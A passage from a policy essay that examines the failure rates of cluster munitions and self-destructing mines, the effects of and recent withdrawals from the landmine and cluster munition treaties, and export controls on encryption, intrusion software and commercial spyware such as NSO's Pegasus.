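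The Kuwaiti evidence is weaker than the Lebanese. Nobody knows how many mines landed in that sector, so nobody can calculate its failure rate. But the evidence does show fairly convincingly that a claim of "no hazardous mines", based on proving-ground tests, was a poor guide to what people would have to clear.

The Gulf War also exposed a problem with the rules for using these mines. Doctrine required units to report where they had scattered mines and how long the timers would run, because a timer protects nobody until it expires. But advancing American troops entered Gator minefields they had not been told about, and some commanders avoided using mines where their own side might have to cross. An army that cannot reliably warn its own soldiers will probably do worse at warning civilians. None of the services could give GAO evidence that the mines had destroyed any Iraqi equipment or slowed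 Iraqi forces.

### What the treaties did about failure rates

Besides the M85 findings, King and colleagues gave the negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty a practical reason to reject a maximum failure rate. Governments and manufacturers test their own weapons, choose the test ground, and mostly keep the details secret, so nobody could check whether a weapon complied.

The choice of definition would also have mattered a great deal. In separate talks on conventional weapons in 2007, Germany proposed ending the use of bomblets with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more. In the Norwegian tests, only about one dud in ten had armed. At that ratio, a type of bomblet could have met Germany's standard even if about 10% of the bomblets were left unexploded on the ground.

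The negotiators instead adopted an exemption based on a weapon's design, in Article 2(2)(c), and an M85 shell fails every part of it. The exemption requires fewer than ten bomblets, each weighing more than 4 kg, but the shell contains 49 that weigh 0.3 kg each. The bomblets also cannot detect a target, and their self-destruct mechanism is a burning charge with no electronic backup.

The limits on number and weight are sensible because they do not depend on any mechanism working. At a failure rate of 10%, a thousand M85 shells containing 49,000 bomblets would leave 4,900 duds, while a thousand exempt weapons containing at most 9,000 submunitions would leave no more than 900. Each of those 900 duds would also be too heavy for a small child to carry off easily. The requirement to find a single target deals with the separate danger during the attack.

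The negotiators still had to take the electronic features largely on trust. King and colleagues excluded target-seeking weapons from their study and noted that firing enough of them for a statistically meaningful result would be prohibitively expensive. The exemption limits the damage if the safeguards fail, but there is little public evidence of how often they do.

The Mine Ban Treaty, by contrast, has no exemption for anti-personnel mines that destroy themselves. GAO's findings cannot have influenced this, because they were published five years after governments signed the treaty, but the difference between the treaties makes sense without them. Better reliability reduces the later danger from bomblets, because a bomblet that works explodes at once. A self-destructing mine that works perfectly may wait 15 days for somebody to come near it, and greater reliability makes it more dangerous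 during that time.

The treaty therefore defines an anti-personnel mine by what sets it off. In line with this definition, an American Army handbook that GAO quotes described a planned shell with seven anti-tank and five anti-personnel mines, all self-destructing, as "not Ottawa compliant" (the treaty was signed in Ottawa) because of the anti-personnel mines. The treaty does not cover anti-tank mines, even though civilians can set them off too.

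### Claims about current weapons

The United States belongs to neither treaty and still relies on reliability figures. If the Department of Defense's 2020 figure of 6 in a million had been true in 1991, fewer than one of the 118,000 mines used in the Gulf War would have stayed active after the set period. The 1,977 mines found in Kuwait and the Army's figure of 2% to 5% are strictly compatible with this, because they refer to mines that failed to explode, many of which would have had dead batteries.

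The figure could well be right about batteries. But the department did not say how it got the number, and 67,000 tests that left no live mines would not be enough on their own to establish a rate that low. According to GAO, the Pentagon said in 2002 that all American mines since 1970 had used the same self-destruct design. Unless that has changed, an army that scatters them today should expect to leave unexploded mines at roughly the old rate, and clearance teams will have to treat each one as live.

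When the Biden administration sent Ukraine artillery shells with older bomblets in 2023, the Pentagon said their dud rate was no higher than 2.35%. This was surprisingly low for bomblets without a self-destruct mechanism. Earlier official figures for the same family of bomblets, cited by Human Rights Watch, range from 3% to 14%. The Pentagon may have chosen better batches, since quality varied widely, and GAO mentions two batches of artillery bomblets in which more than 40% had failed in 1990. But the 2.35% figure came from tests, and the M85's dud rate in Lebanon was about nine times its rate in the Norwegian tests. The multiple may be different in Ukraine, but the dud rate there was probably also higher than in tests.

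The United States still holds its next generation of shells to the type of standard that the treaty rejected. A 2008 policy required new cluster munitions to have a dud rate below 1% and set a deadline of 2019 for giving up the old ones. Replacements came slowly, and in 2017 the Pentagon let its forces keep the old weapons until it had enough safer ones. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* reports that the Pentagon has signed a $210 million contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for a 155 mm shell called the XM1208. Its designers aimed for a dud rate below 1%. An Army spokesman said the shell had passed all required tests.

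The XM1208 may leave fewer duds than the M85. It releases nine bomblets per shell instead of 49, so even at a failure rate of 10% it would leave about one dud per shell instead of five. The bomblets also explode in the air, so soft ground should not stop them from going off, as it can with impact fuzes. They could still fail for other reasons, such as ageing parts or damage when the shell opens.

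The shell carries nine bomblets, just under the treaty's limit of ten, but it would almost certainly not qualify for the exemption. Each bomblet would have to weigh more than 4 kg, so nine would weigh over 36 kg, and a comparable Israeli shell weighs 43 kg including its casing. Each bomblet also sprays 1,200 pieces of tungsten, so it does not appear to be designed to detect and hit a single target, as the exemption requires.

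The XM1208 has no record in war. Human Rights Watch says that the United States has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009. Photographs from Lebanon suggest that Israel has recently fired the M999, the shell on which the XM1208 is based, but The Intercept quotes a munitions analyst who says there is no public data on how often it fails. The XM1208 is therefore in a similar position to the M85 before 2006, with a good design and good test results that nobody outside the armed forces can check.

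The mines near Shiraz in March 2026 raise a similar problem. Analysts who studied the photographs identified them as BLU-91/B mines, the anti-tank part of the Gator system from the Gulf War. CBS News reported in *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* that, according to Iranian state media, the devices had killed several people and some had exploded when people handled them. CBS News could not verify the images. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have the Gator system.

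AFP's *Iran Guards say dismantled US, Israeli 'cluster bombs' in southern province* (2026) reports that, two days after the photographs appeared, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had found and destroyed 122 unexploded "cluster bombs" around Shiraz and in several towns. This may not be another case of safeguards failing. It is unclear whether the 122 included any mines, but if they did, a mine with a 15-day timer would still have been active after two days by design. Any deaths in that period would show the limits of the safeguard rather than a fault in it.

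Calculating a failure rate for Shiraz would require knowing how many mines fell there, on what date, and how long their timers were set to run. If American forces dropped the mines, they should have this information, since their doctrine requires them to record it.

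## What the weapons bans changed

A ban avoids the risk that a fuze will fail, but only if armies obey it. The two treaties have clearly changed which weapons their members own and, with some exceptions, how those members fight. It is much harder to show how many deaths and injuries they have prevented.

### Stockpiles and the conduct of members

The campaigns behind both treaties publish yearly compliance reports through a joint organisation, the ICBL-CMC. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025) reports that 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 members of the cluster munitions convention have destroyed 179 million bomblets. At the M85's failure rate in Lebanon, firing all of these bomblets would have left almost 18 million duds.

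Armies would never have used the whole of either stock, and they would have scrapped some anyway because of age. But even a small share matters, because destroying a mine in a warehouse is far easier than destroying one in a field. Clearance teams destroyed about 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). If armies had laid 1% of the 55 million mines, clearing them at that rate would have taken almost five years.

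Mines Action Canada says there has been no confirmed use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any state after it joined the convention banning them. Someone used cluster munitions in northern Mali, a member state, in May 2026, but Human Rights Watch (2026) says it was not possible to confirm who.

The record on mines is more mixed. Ukraine has used them despite being a member of the treaty that bans them. Thailand accused Cambodia, another member, of using them along their disputed border in 2025, which Cambodia denied. Greece should have destroyed its stock by 2008 but still has some. Armed groups have used mines in ten member states, but the treaty does not bind these groups directly.

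Both records probably make the treaties look stronger than they are. Most members have not fought a war in which they badly wanted the weapon, so they have given up little by not using it. Ukraine is the clearest case of a member that did want it.

### Recorded casualties since 1999

The campaigns' researchers count everyone they can identify who was killed or injured by mines or other leftover explosives, including cluster munition duds. The figures below for years before 2024 are rounded and come from earlier editions of Landmine Monitor.

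| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 9,200 |
| 2013 | 3,300 |
| 2016 | 8,600 |
| 2020 | 7,100 |
| 2022 | 4,700 |
| 2023 | 5,800 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Recorded casualties fell by almost two thirds in the treaty's first 14 years, then rose sharply during the wars in Syria, Yemen, Libya and elsewhere. The 2025 total was more than double that of 2013 but about a quarter below that of 1999. The real decline since 1999 may be larger, because the researchers had only just begun counting then and probably missed more people than in later years.

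The total also includes many casualties from weapons that governments did not give up when they joined the treaty. ICBL-CMC attributes a third of the casualties in 2024 to improvised mines. The treaty bans these mines if the victim sets them off, but armed groups make many of them. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, about a quarter of the total. This figure is a better measure of the treaty's effect. It tripled between 2020 and 2024 to its highest level since 2011, which is discouraging.

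Progress on land has been steadier. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, and that 32 members have cleared every known minefield. Croatia finished in early 2026, 31 years after its war ended. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) lists at least 65 states and other areas with suspected or confirmed contamination, so the count of 57 may have been too low.

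### Wars, money and the states outside

Casualties depend heavily on where people are fighting and where they are returning home. The world total rose by 650 between 2024 and 2025, and Syria accounted for 587 of the increase. ABC News attributes the increase to the large numbers of Syrians who returned after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. They are being hurt mainly by explosives left over from the war.

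Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the 2025 casualties. New use certainly contributed in Myanmar and Ukraine, but it doesn't explain most of the rise in casualties. The five European withdrawals cannot explain it either, because the first three took effect only four days before the end of the year.

Clearance also depends on funding, which came to $1.07 billion worldwide in 2024. The United States, which never joined the mine treaty, was one of the three largest donors that year, but it froze its funding for the whole sector in 2025 (UN News, 2025). MAG says that less land was cleared or otherwise released as safe in 2025. Members of the cluster munitions convention, however, released 15% more land than in 2024.

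The treaty obliges members to clear their land within ten years, and this deadline probably helped to attract donors. Some of what the clearance money achieved is therefore an effect of the treaty, and subtracting all of it would understate what the treaty did. It is hard to say by how much, because a government can pay for clearance without accepting the ban, as the United States has done.

Finally, the states that use mines most heavily stayed out of the treaty. Myanmar's army has used them every year since 1999. Myanmar and Syria, both non-members, accounted for half of the world's recorded casualties in 2025. Governments that expected to need mines had more reason not to join, so members and non-members already differed before the treaty, and a simple comparison of the two groups would overstate its effect.

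António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has said that the treaty's rules "saved countless lives". This is quite plausible, given how many mines armies destroyed and how much land they cleared, but we can't determine from the casualty series whether the rules saved thousands of lives or hundreds of thousands.

### What a perfect fuze would have prevented in 2025

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. Mines Action Canada attributes 946 of these casualties to attacks and 117 to remnants, mostly unexploded bomblets. So even if every bomblet ever fired had destroyed itself, attacks would still have caused about 89% of the year's recorded casualties.

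In the wartime raid on Grimsby, by contrast, most of the casualties came after the attack. Ukraine recorded at least 927 of the 2025 casualties, so that year's figures mostly reflect one war. In countries where the fighting ended long ago, such as Laos, all the casualties come from remnants.

Casualty figures for a single year also understate the harm from duds, which can injure people for decades after an attack. If the duds from the 2025 attacks injured 20 people a year, they would match the 946 attack casualties after about 47 years. Bomblets can remain dangerous for that long, and they still injure people in Laos more than 50 years after the bombing stopped. As in Syria, casualties from remnants may also rise once Ukrainians return to land near the front.

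Even with these corrections, the figures weaken the case for permitting cluster munitions with better fuzes. Besides the fuzes, supporters would need rules about where armies may fire these weapons and evidence that commanders follow those rules.

A commander without cluster shells would probably fire something else at the same target, and ordinary shells also kill bystanders. A ban would therefore have prevented only some of the 946 attack casualties, and perhaps few of them if the replacement was just as deadly. It would more clearly have prevented dud casualties, because weapons with a single warhead leave far fewer duds. The campaign's original emphasis on duds may be more defensible than it looks from the raw figures, at least for judging what a ban would change.

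### Why five states left the mine treaty

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention, citing Russia's behaviour and the claim that the weapons had improved. That month the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". The three Baltic states left on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026 and Poland on February 20. The Arms Control Association calls these five withdrawals the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

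The five governments argue partly that Russia, their neighbour, is not bound by the ban. This was already true when they joined, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Nor is a Finnish minefield more useful because Russia also has mines. The governments have changed their view of how likely an invasion is and what it would look like.

*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study of the Finnish decision by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine. It also lists political changes in Finland and the United States, and Finland's demography and economy. Demography presumably matters because a minefield lets fewer soldiers hold more ground.

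Their own armed forces had recently been much less keen. The Finnish Defence Forces said in 2022 that they did not see anti-personnel mines as a "critical and necessary capability". In January 2024 the Latvian commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines were ineffective against mechanised infantry and that watching minefields around the clock would take a lot of people. In December 2024, three months before the ministers recommended leaving the treaty, his Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee that there was no need to leave.

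This is awkward for the governments, but not conclusive. Officers are likely to say they can manage under a treaty their country has signed. Russia has also come to rely more on small groups of infantry in Ukraine, and mines work better against them than against armoured columns. Finland finished reviewing the question in March 2025 but did not publish the review, so outsiders cannot check why the government changed its mind.

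Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* (2025) predicts that the humanitarian impact of leaving "will far outweigh any marginal military advantages", but it doesn't estimate either. The prediction depends on whether there is a war. Mines that stay in a Finnish depot will injure almost nobody, and if they help to deter an invasion, they could save many lives. If deterrence fails, some may remain in Finnish forests for decades.

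The other part of the case is a promise to use mines responsibly. ABC 17 News reports that all five states say they will keep to their humanitarian principles, and that Finland stressed it would use mines humanely. The promise has some legal support because all five still belong to Amended Protocol II, which sets rules for marking, recording and clearing minefields. In effect, they have moved from a total ban to a design standard with conditions.

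The governments are probably sincere, and Finland has a well-trained army that would be defending its own people. But Blagden's conditions for careful use also included a short war and a fairly static front, and Finland cannot guarantee either. Finland would use the mines against a Russian advance, which could itself trigger the protocol's exception for armies forced out of a mined area.

So far the five have planned and bought more than they have done in the field. None of them is among the new users of mines that ABC News lists from Landmine Monitor 2026, published in November. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they intend to produce mines. *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* (Tara, 2026) reports that the Finnish army hopes domestic production will begin by 2028. *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), in the newspaper Demokraatti, adds that about half a dozen Finnish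 companies could make the mines, but the army is still gauging their interest and has not signed a contract. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the treaty in 2012, so buying a million would roughly restore its old stock.

### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because the treaty does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty during the war. ICBL-CMC says that the treaty does not allow this either. According to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025), Switzerland decided in October to object because it considered the suspension incompatible with international law.

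Ukraine's legal position looks weak, but its military argument is easy to understand. Its foreign ministry says Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Ukraine is also likely to suffer most from any mines it lays, since they will be in its own soil. About 132,000 square kilometres of the country, more than a fifth of its territory, may already contain mines or other explosives.

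Without the rule against leaving in wartime, a promise never to use a weapon would mean little, because a government could drop it as soon as it wanted the weapon. But the rule also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace. ICBL-CMC noted that the five European withdrawals would take effect only if those states did not enter an armed conflict during the six-month notice period. This may have encouraged them not to wait.

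### Do bans bind only careful armies?

Critics often say that weapons bans mainly bind the armies that would have used the weapon carefully. The mine treaty's membership gives this some support. Before the withdrawals, every EU country and every NATO member except the United States belonged to the treaty, while Russia and Myanmar stayed out.

However, Angola, Cambodia, Mozambique and Bosnia also joined, and careless use of mines had done enormous damage in all four. India and Pakistan, whose wars Blagden singled out as examples of careful use, did not join. So the split between members and non-members was not simply one between careful and careless armies. A better version of the criticism is that governments join when they do not expect to need the weapon and leave when they do. The five withdrawals and Ukraine's attempted suspension fit this pattern. Lebanon is a partial exception. It recently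 joined the mine treaty even though neighbouring Israel has not, but its army could hardly expect mines to stop an Israeli attack.

Campaigners reply that a treaty also restrains countries that haven't joined it, by stigmatizing the weapon. ICBL-CMC lists 12 countries outside the mine treaty that produce anti-personnel mines or have not ruled it out, and only four of them appeared to be actively producing or developing mines in 2025. Israel, which is outside the cluster munitions convention, said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapons. The United States supplied Ukraine with cluster shells in 2023 but waited until November 2024 to announce it was sending anti-personnel mines. One reason for the delay may be that Ukraine belonged to the mine treaty but not the cluster munitions convention.

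Some of the evidence for stigma is weaker than it looks. Campaigners often mention the American moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines, which lasted from 1992 until the transfers to Ukraine in 2024. The mine ban treaty cannot have caused the moratorium, because governments did not sign the treaty until 1997. The campaign against mines may have influenced both.

Stigma also seems to fade when an army thinks it needs the weapon. Israel has resumed production of cluster munitions under its contract with the Pentagon. Mines Action Canada reports evidence of new production in eight other countries, including Poland and Romania, and the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send more cluster munitions to Ukraine. Iran has advertised anti-personnel mines for export. Other members of the mine treaty have done little to make leaving embarrassing. At least 22 expressed concern about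 the withdrawals, but ICBL-CMC describes the public reaction as "relatively muted".

If stigma does restrain outsiders, a careful army that leaves a treaty does more harm by making the weapon look respectable again than it would with its own mines. Leaving may also make it harder to work with allies. FOI expects joint operations between Finland and Sweden to be particularly difficult, because Sweden is still in the treaty and interprets it strictly. A government that fears invasion will probably accept these drawbacks, as all five did.

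## Can sales be limited to responsible buyers? Encryption, intrusion software and spyware

A ban takes a weapon away from careful armies as well as careless ones. Export licensing is meant to avoid this by letting companies sell only to buyers who will probably behave responsibly. It works only if officials can identify those buyers in advance and someone notices when officials get it wrong.

### How an export licence works

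The procedure is broadly the same for encryption, spyware and AI chips:

1. The government publishes a control list, which describes sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge by their features. Many entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees on common lists but leaves each member to enforce them.
2. The seller classifies its product by finding the entry that fits. If none does, the product can usually go abroad freely, unless the seller knows of a forbidden use or the buyer is on a separate list of restricted parties.
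3. The buyer signs an end-user statement, which says who will use the product and for what, and often includes a promise not to resell it.
4. Officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. In the United States the Commerce Department decides most civilian and dual-use cases, usually after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy.
5. After delivery, officials may check that the product is where the buyer said it would be.

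Four of the five steps happen before anyone has used the product, so granting a licence mostly means predicting how the buyer will use it. The last step works better for machines than for software, because an inspector can compare serial numbers in a warehouse but cannot tell from visiting a police force whose phones the force has been reading.

The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations. Nobody may supply them with most American products without a licence. A spyware company on this list loses access to American technology but can still sell its own products.

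### Encryption

For most of the 1990s the United States controlled strong encryption as a munition. The only versions companies could easily export were weak ones, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days by trying values on about 120 ordinary workstations. The limit was in effect an unusual design standard, because it required products to protect their users less well.

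The National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI had the most to lose from exports of stronger encryption. The NSA intercepted foreign communications and wanted to keep reading them. The FBI feared that drug traffickers and terrorists would use encryption to make court-approved wiretaps useless. Encryption was already legal inside the United States, but many companies preferred to make one version for every market, so the export limit also weakened the encryption in products that Americans used. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly while government agencies held copies of the keys, but hardly anyone wanted to buy it.

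Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the dispute. Its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The committee accepted that encryption would make some investigations harder, but said it also prevents crimes such as the theft of company secrets, so law enforcement had reasons both to support and to oppose its wider use. Thirteen of the sixteen members had security clearances, so it was hard to argue that seeing the secret evidence would have changed their conclusion.

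The committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them, and making products with 56-bit keys easy to export. This advice was soon out of date. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Foreign companies were also supplying encryption that American companies could not freely export. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail encryption of any strength, after a single technical review, to every country except seven that it accused of sponsoring terrorism.

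The rule was still causing some damage fifteen years after it ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick a visitor's browser into using one. A policy meant to make foreigners easier to spy on had left ordinary internet users, including Americans, more vulnerable to theft.

### What the wiretap figures show

American courts publish yearly wiretap figures, which allow a partial check on the FBI's fear. According to the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder, investigators decrypted the messages in every reported case where they met encryption in 2010. The Washington Times (2016) reported that encryption was still a rare obstacle in 2015. Encryption became a common obstacle as messaging apps began to encrypt by default, and U.S. Courts' figures for 2024 and its *Wiretap Report 2025* both show hundreds of cases. The table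 combines federal and state wiretaps.

| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Of these, messages investigators could not read |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

Encryption defeated investigators in about 0.3% of authorised wiretaps in 2015 and 28% in 2025. The true 2025 share is probably higher, because prosecutors had sent in no data on 329 of that year's 1,735 wiretaps, and excluding those raises the figure to about 35%. So the FBI's fear looked mistaken for well over a decade after the controls ended, but then largely came true.

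These figures may still understate the problem. In 2015 a senior FBI official, Amy Hess, said that agents who expect a suspect to use an encrypted device are "not going to pursue it", so the case never appears in the count. The total number of wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, as one would expect if agents were giving up on them. But most of the fall was in drug cases, and changes in enforcement priorities could also explain it. The Intercept (2015) reports that neither Hess nor a Justice Department lawyer who appeared with her could say how often encryption stopped an investigation.

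The statistics also exclude locked phones, because a wiretap intercepts messages in transit. In 2018 the FBI admitted that its widely quoted count of nearly 7,800 phones it could not open was several times too high. There are no public figures on the foreign intelligence that the NSA lost, although preventing that loss was the strongest official reason for controlling exports.

Other omissions make encryption look more harmful than it was. Investigators who couldn't read some of a suspect's messages may have read others or found different evidence. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3% in 2025 even though the number of wiretaps fell by 24%. Nobody counts the frauds and break-ins that encryption prevented. Even a perfect count of blocked wiretaps would not measure what the old controls would have achieved, because criminals could have used the foreign products. I still think relaxing the controls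 was right, but mainly because it benefited everyone else and substitutes were available, not because the feared harm failed to appear.

### Intrusion software and its defenders

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and activists found that European companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that were arresting protesters. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement responded by adding "intrusion software" to their control list. They defined it as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

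The entry controlled systems for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and technical knowledge for developing such software, but not the software itself. The drafters hoped this would restrict companies selling complete surveillance systems but not individual researchers who had found a flaw. However, a device's manufacturer also needs to know how it can be broken into in order to fix it.

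The Commerce Department published a draft American rule in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with a policy of normally refusing products that included undisclosed flaws. Security researchers objected that this would catch much of their ordinary work:

- A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might need a licence to explain it to the company.
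- An international business might need one before its American staff could share details of an attack with colleagues abroad.
- Companies that break into a client's network with permission, to test its defences, use tools very much like those of criminals.

Google said it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can repair them, because of legal complications under the Wassenaar rules. Licensing delays can be dangerous because criminals who know about a flaw can use it while researchers wait for a licence.

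The draft was very poorly targeted by the measure that Anderljung and Hazell propose. It would have stopped or slowed much defensive work, and its effect on misuse would have depended on companies in other countries following similar rules. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and did not adopt the draft.

The United States then persuaded the other Wassenaar members to change the entry. In December 2017 they exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the software control, which had covered tools that operate intrusion software, to tools for the "command and control" of such software. The Commerce Department issued a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. It allows most exports of these tools without an individual licence, but keeps stricter conditions for governments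 and some other buyers in countries that raise security or human rights concerns. A seller also needs a licence if it has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without their owners' permission.

The final version is much better because it depends less on what the tool is and more on who receives it and why. But it relies on the seller knowing the buyer's plans, which a dishonest buyer will conceal. There is also little public evidence on how many harmful sales the rule has stopped, so its effect on attackers is unclear. The dispute does show that a badly drafted control can harm defenders.

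### NSO Group's promise

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, sells a program called Pegasus that can take over a phone without its owner touching anything. The operator can then read messages, including encrypted ones, and switch on the microphone. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime. Israel's defence ministry must approve each export. When the United States put the company on its Entity List in 2021, NSO replied that its controls had led to "multiple terminations" of contracts with agencies that misused its products, according to Arab News.

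This is an in-principle claim that depends on NSO and Israel choosing buyers well and cutting off those who prove irresponsible. Pegasus does seem to have legitimate uses. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Mexican authorities had used Pegasus to help capture the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, and that European investigators had used it against terrorist plots and a child-abuse ring.

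Evidence of abuse comes mainly from people who examine phones. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages promising secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He sent them to the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that the link in them would have installed Pegasus. The Citizen Lab later found that journalists and lawyers had also been targeted with Pegasus in Mexico, whose government had used it against El Chapo.

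In 2021 a group of news organisations investigated a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined 67 of the phones and found signs of infection or attempted infection on 37. That proportion is not a misuse rate, because the reporters chose phones whose owners they could identify and persuade to take part. NSO denied that the list was a list of its targets.

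WhatsApp's data come closer to a misuse rate. In 2019 the company sued NSO over an attack on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp's head said the targets included more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists, according to Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). That is at least 7% of the targets if each person had one device. The true rate could be considerably higher, because the investigators would not have recognised every improper target, and some, such as a politician's spouse, would fit neither category. It could also be somewhat lower, because a journalist may occasionally be a genuine suspect. The figure covers only one method of attack over a few weeks, and it doesn't show what share of NSO's customers were responsible buyers.

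NSO has also said that it does not know whom its customers target. If that is true, it cannot discover most abuses itself and has to wait for outsiders to find the spyware on a victim's phone. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) casts doubt on the claim, because documents from the WhatsApp case suggest that NSO, rather than its customers, operated Pegasus. A company that runs the program could do much more to prevent abuse than one that only sells it, and would bear more of the blame.

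The Israeli licence did not make up for these weaknesses. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, says Israel has approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. A licensing authority considers its own country's interests, which may include good relations with a government that spies on its critics. Selling only to democracies would not have been enough either, since agencies in Poland and Spain have also misused spyware.

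### The WhatsApp judgment

A court found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages the following May. Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reports that the judge then reduced the damages as excessive but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again. The original award was more than two thirds of NSO's 2020 revenue of $243 million. The reduced award was less than 2% of that revenue, so the injunction was probably the more serious penalty.

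The injunction proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, asked the court to hold NSO in contempt. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) reports that Meta said it had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick users into opening harmful links. Meta's investigator had found 23 new accounts with technical signs that Meta associated with NSO's testing. But Meta would not detail how it had recognised them, because spyware companies could use the details to avoid detection.

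On October 16 the judge refused to hold NSO in contempt. In her view, WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. The decision is fair to a defendant who has to answer the evidence, but it means victims can prove misuse in public only by making the next case harder to detect. Courts sometimes let lawyers or independent experts see secret evidence without publishing it, which seems worth trying before concluding that liability cannot work here.

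### Executive Order 14093

In March 2023 President Biden signed an order that applied the argument from the record to the government's own purchases. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14093* (2023), American agencies may not use commercial spyware in operations if they determine that it poses significant security risks to the government or significant risks of improper use by foreigners. Evidence of the second risk can include any of the following:

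- A foreign government or person has used the product, or another product from the same company, to spy on journalists, activists or political figures in order to intimidate them or suppress dissent.
- A foreign government or person has used it to track an American without proper legal authority.
- The company sells spyware to governments that the State Department credibly reports as engaging in systematic political repression.

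A company's record still counts if it renames its product or promises that American agencies will be more careful, but the record does not automatically rule the company out. Agencies must also consider whether the company knew about the risk and whether it has acted on it, for example by cancelling a contract. This gives companies a reason to cut off abusive customers, which a permanent exclusion would not. A senior official must certify that a product is acceptable before an agency uses it, and can waive the prohibition for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances.

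The order is narrower than its reputation. *Spy Games*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the order does not address spyware the government makes itself or mention purchases by states and cities. The order also bases its restrictions on what foreign buyers have done with a product, so it does little to prevent abuse by an American agency.

The order appears to still be in force. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that the Trump administration had no plans to rescind it. In an April 2026 letter, the immigration enforcement agency, ICE (2026), told members of Congress that it was using a "specific tool" against drug traffickers' encrypted communications and that its acting director had certified the tool under the order. ICE did not name the tool or describe the evidence in the letter. The Office of Rep. Summer Lee, one of the members who had asked about it, complained that Congress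 could not verify what safeguards existed.

Their questions were about Graphite, spyware made by Paragon Solutions. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, wrote in a letter that more than 90 journalists and members of civil society have been targets of Graphite (HSGAC, 2026). ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024, stopped work on it the next month and revived it in August 2025. Paragon's defenders could point out that the company ended its contract with Italian agencies in 2025, as LAist reports, and that the order encourages this kind of remedy.

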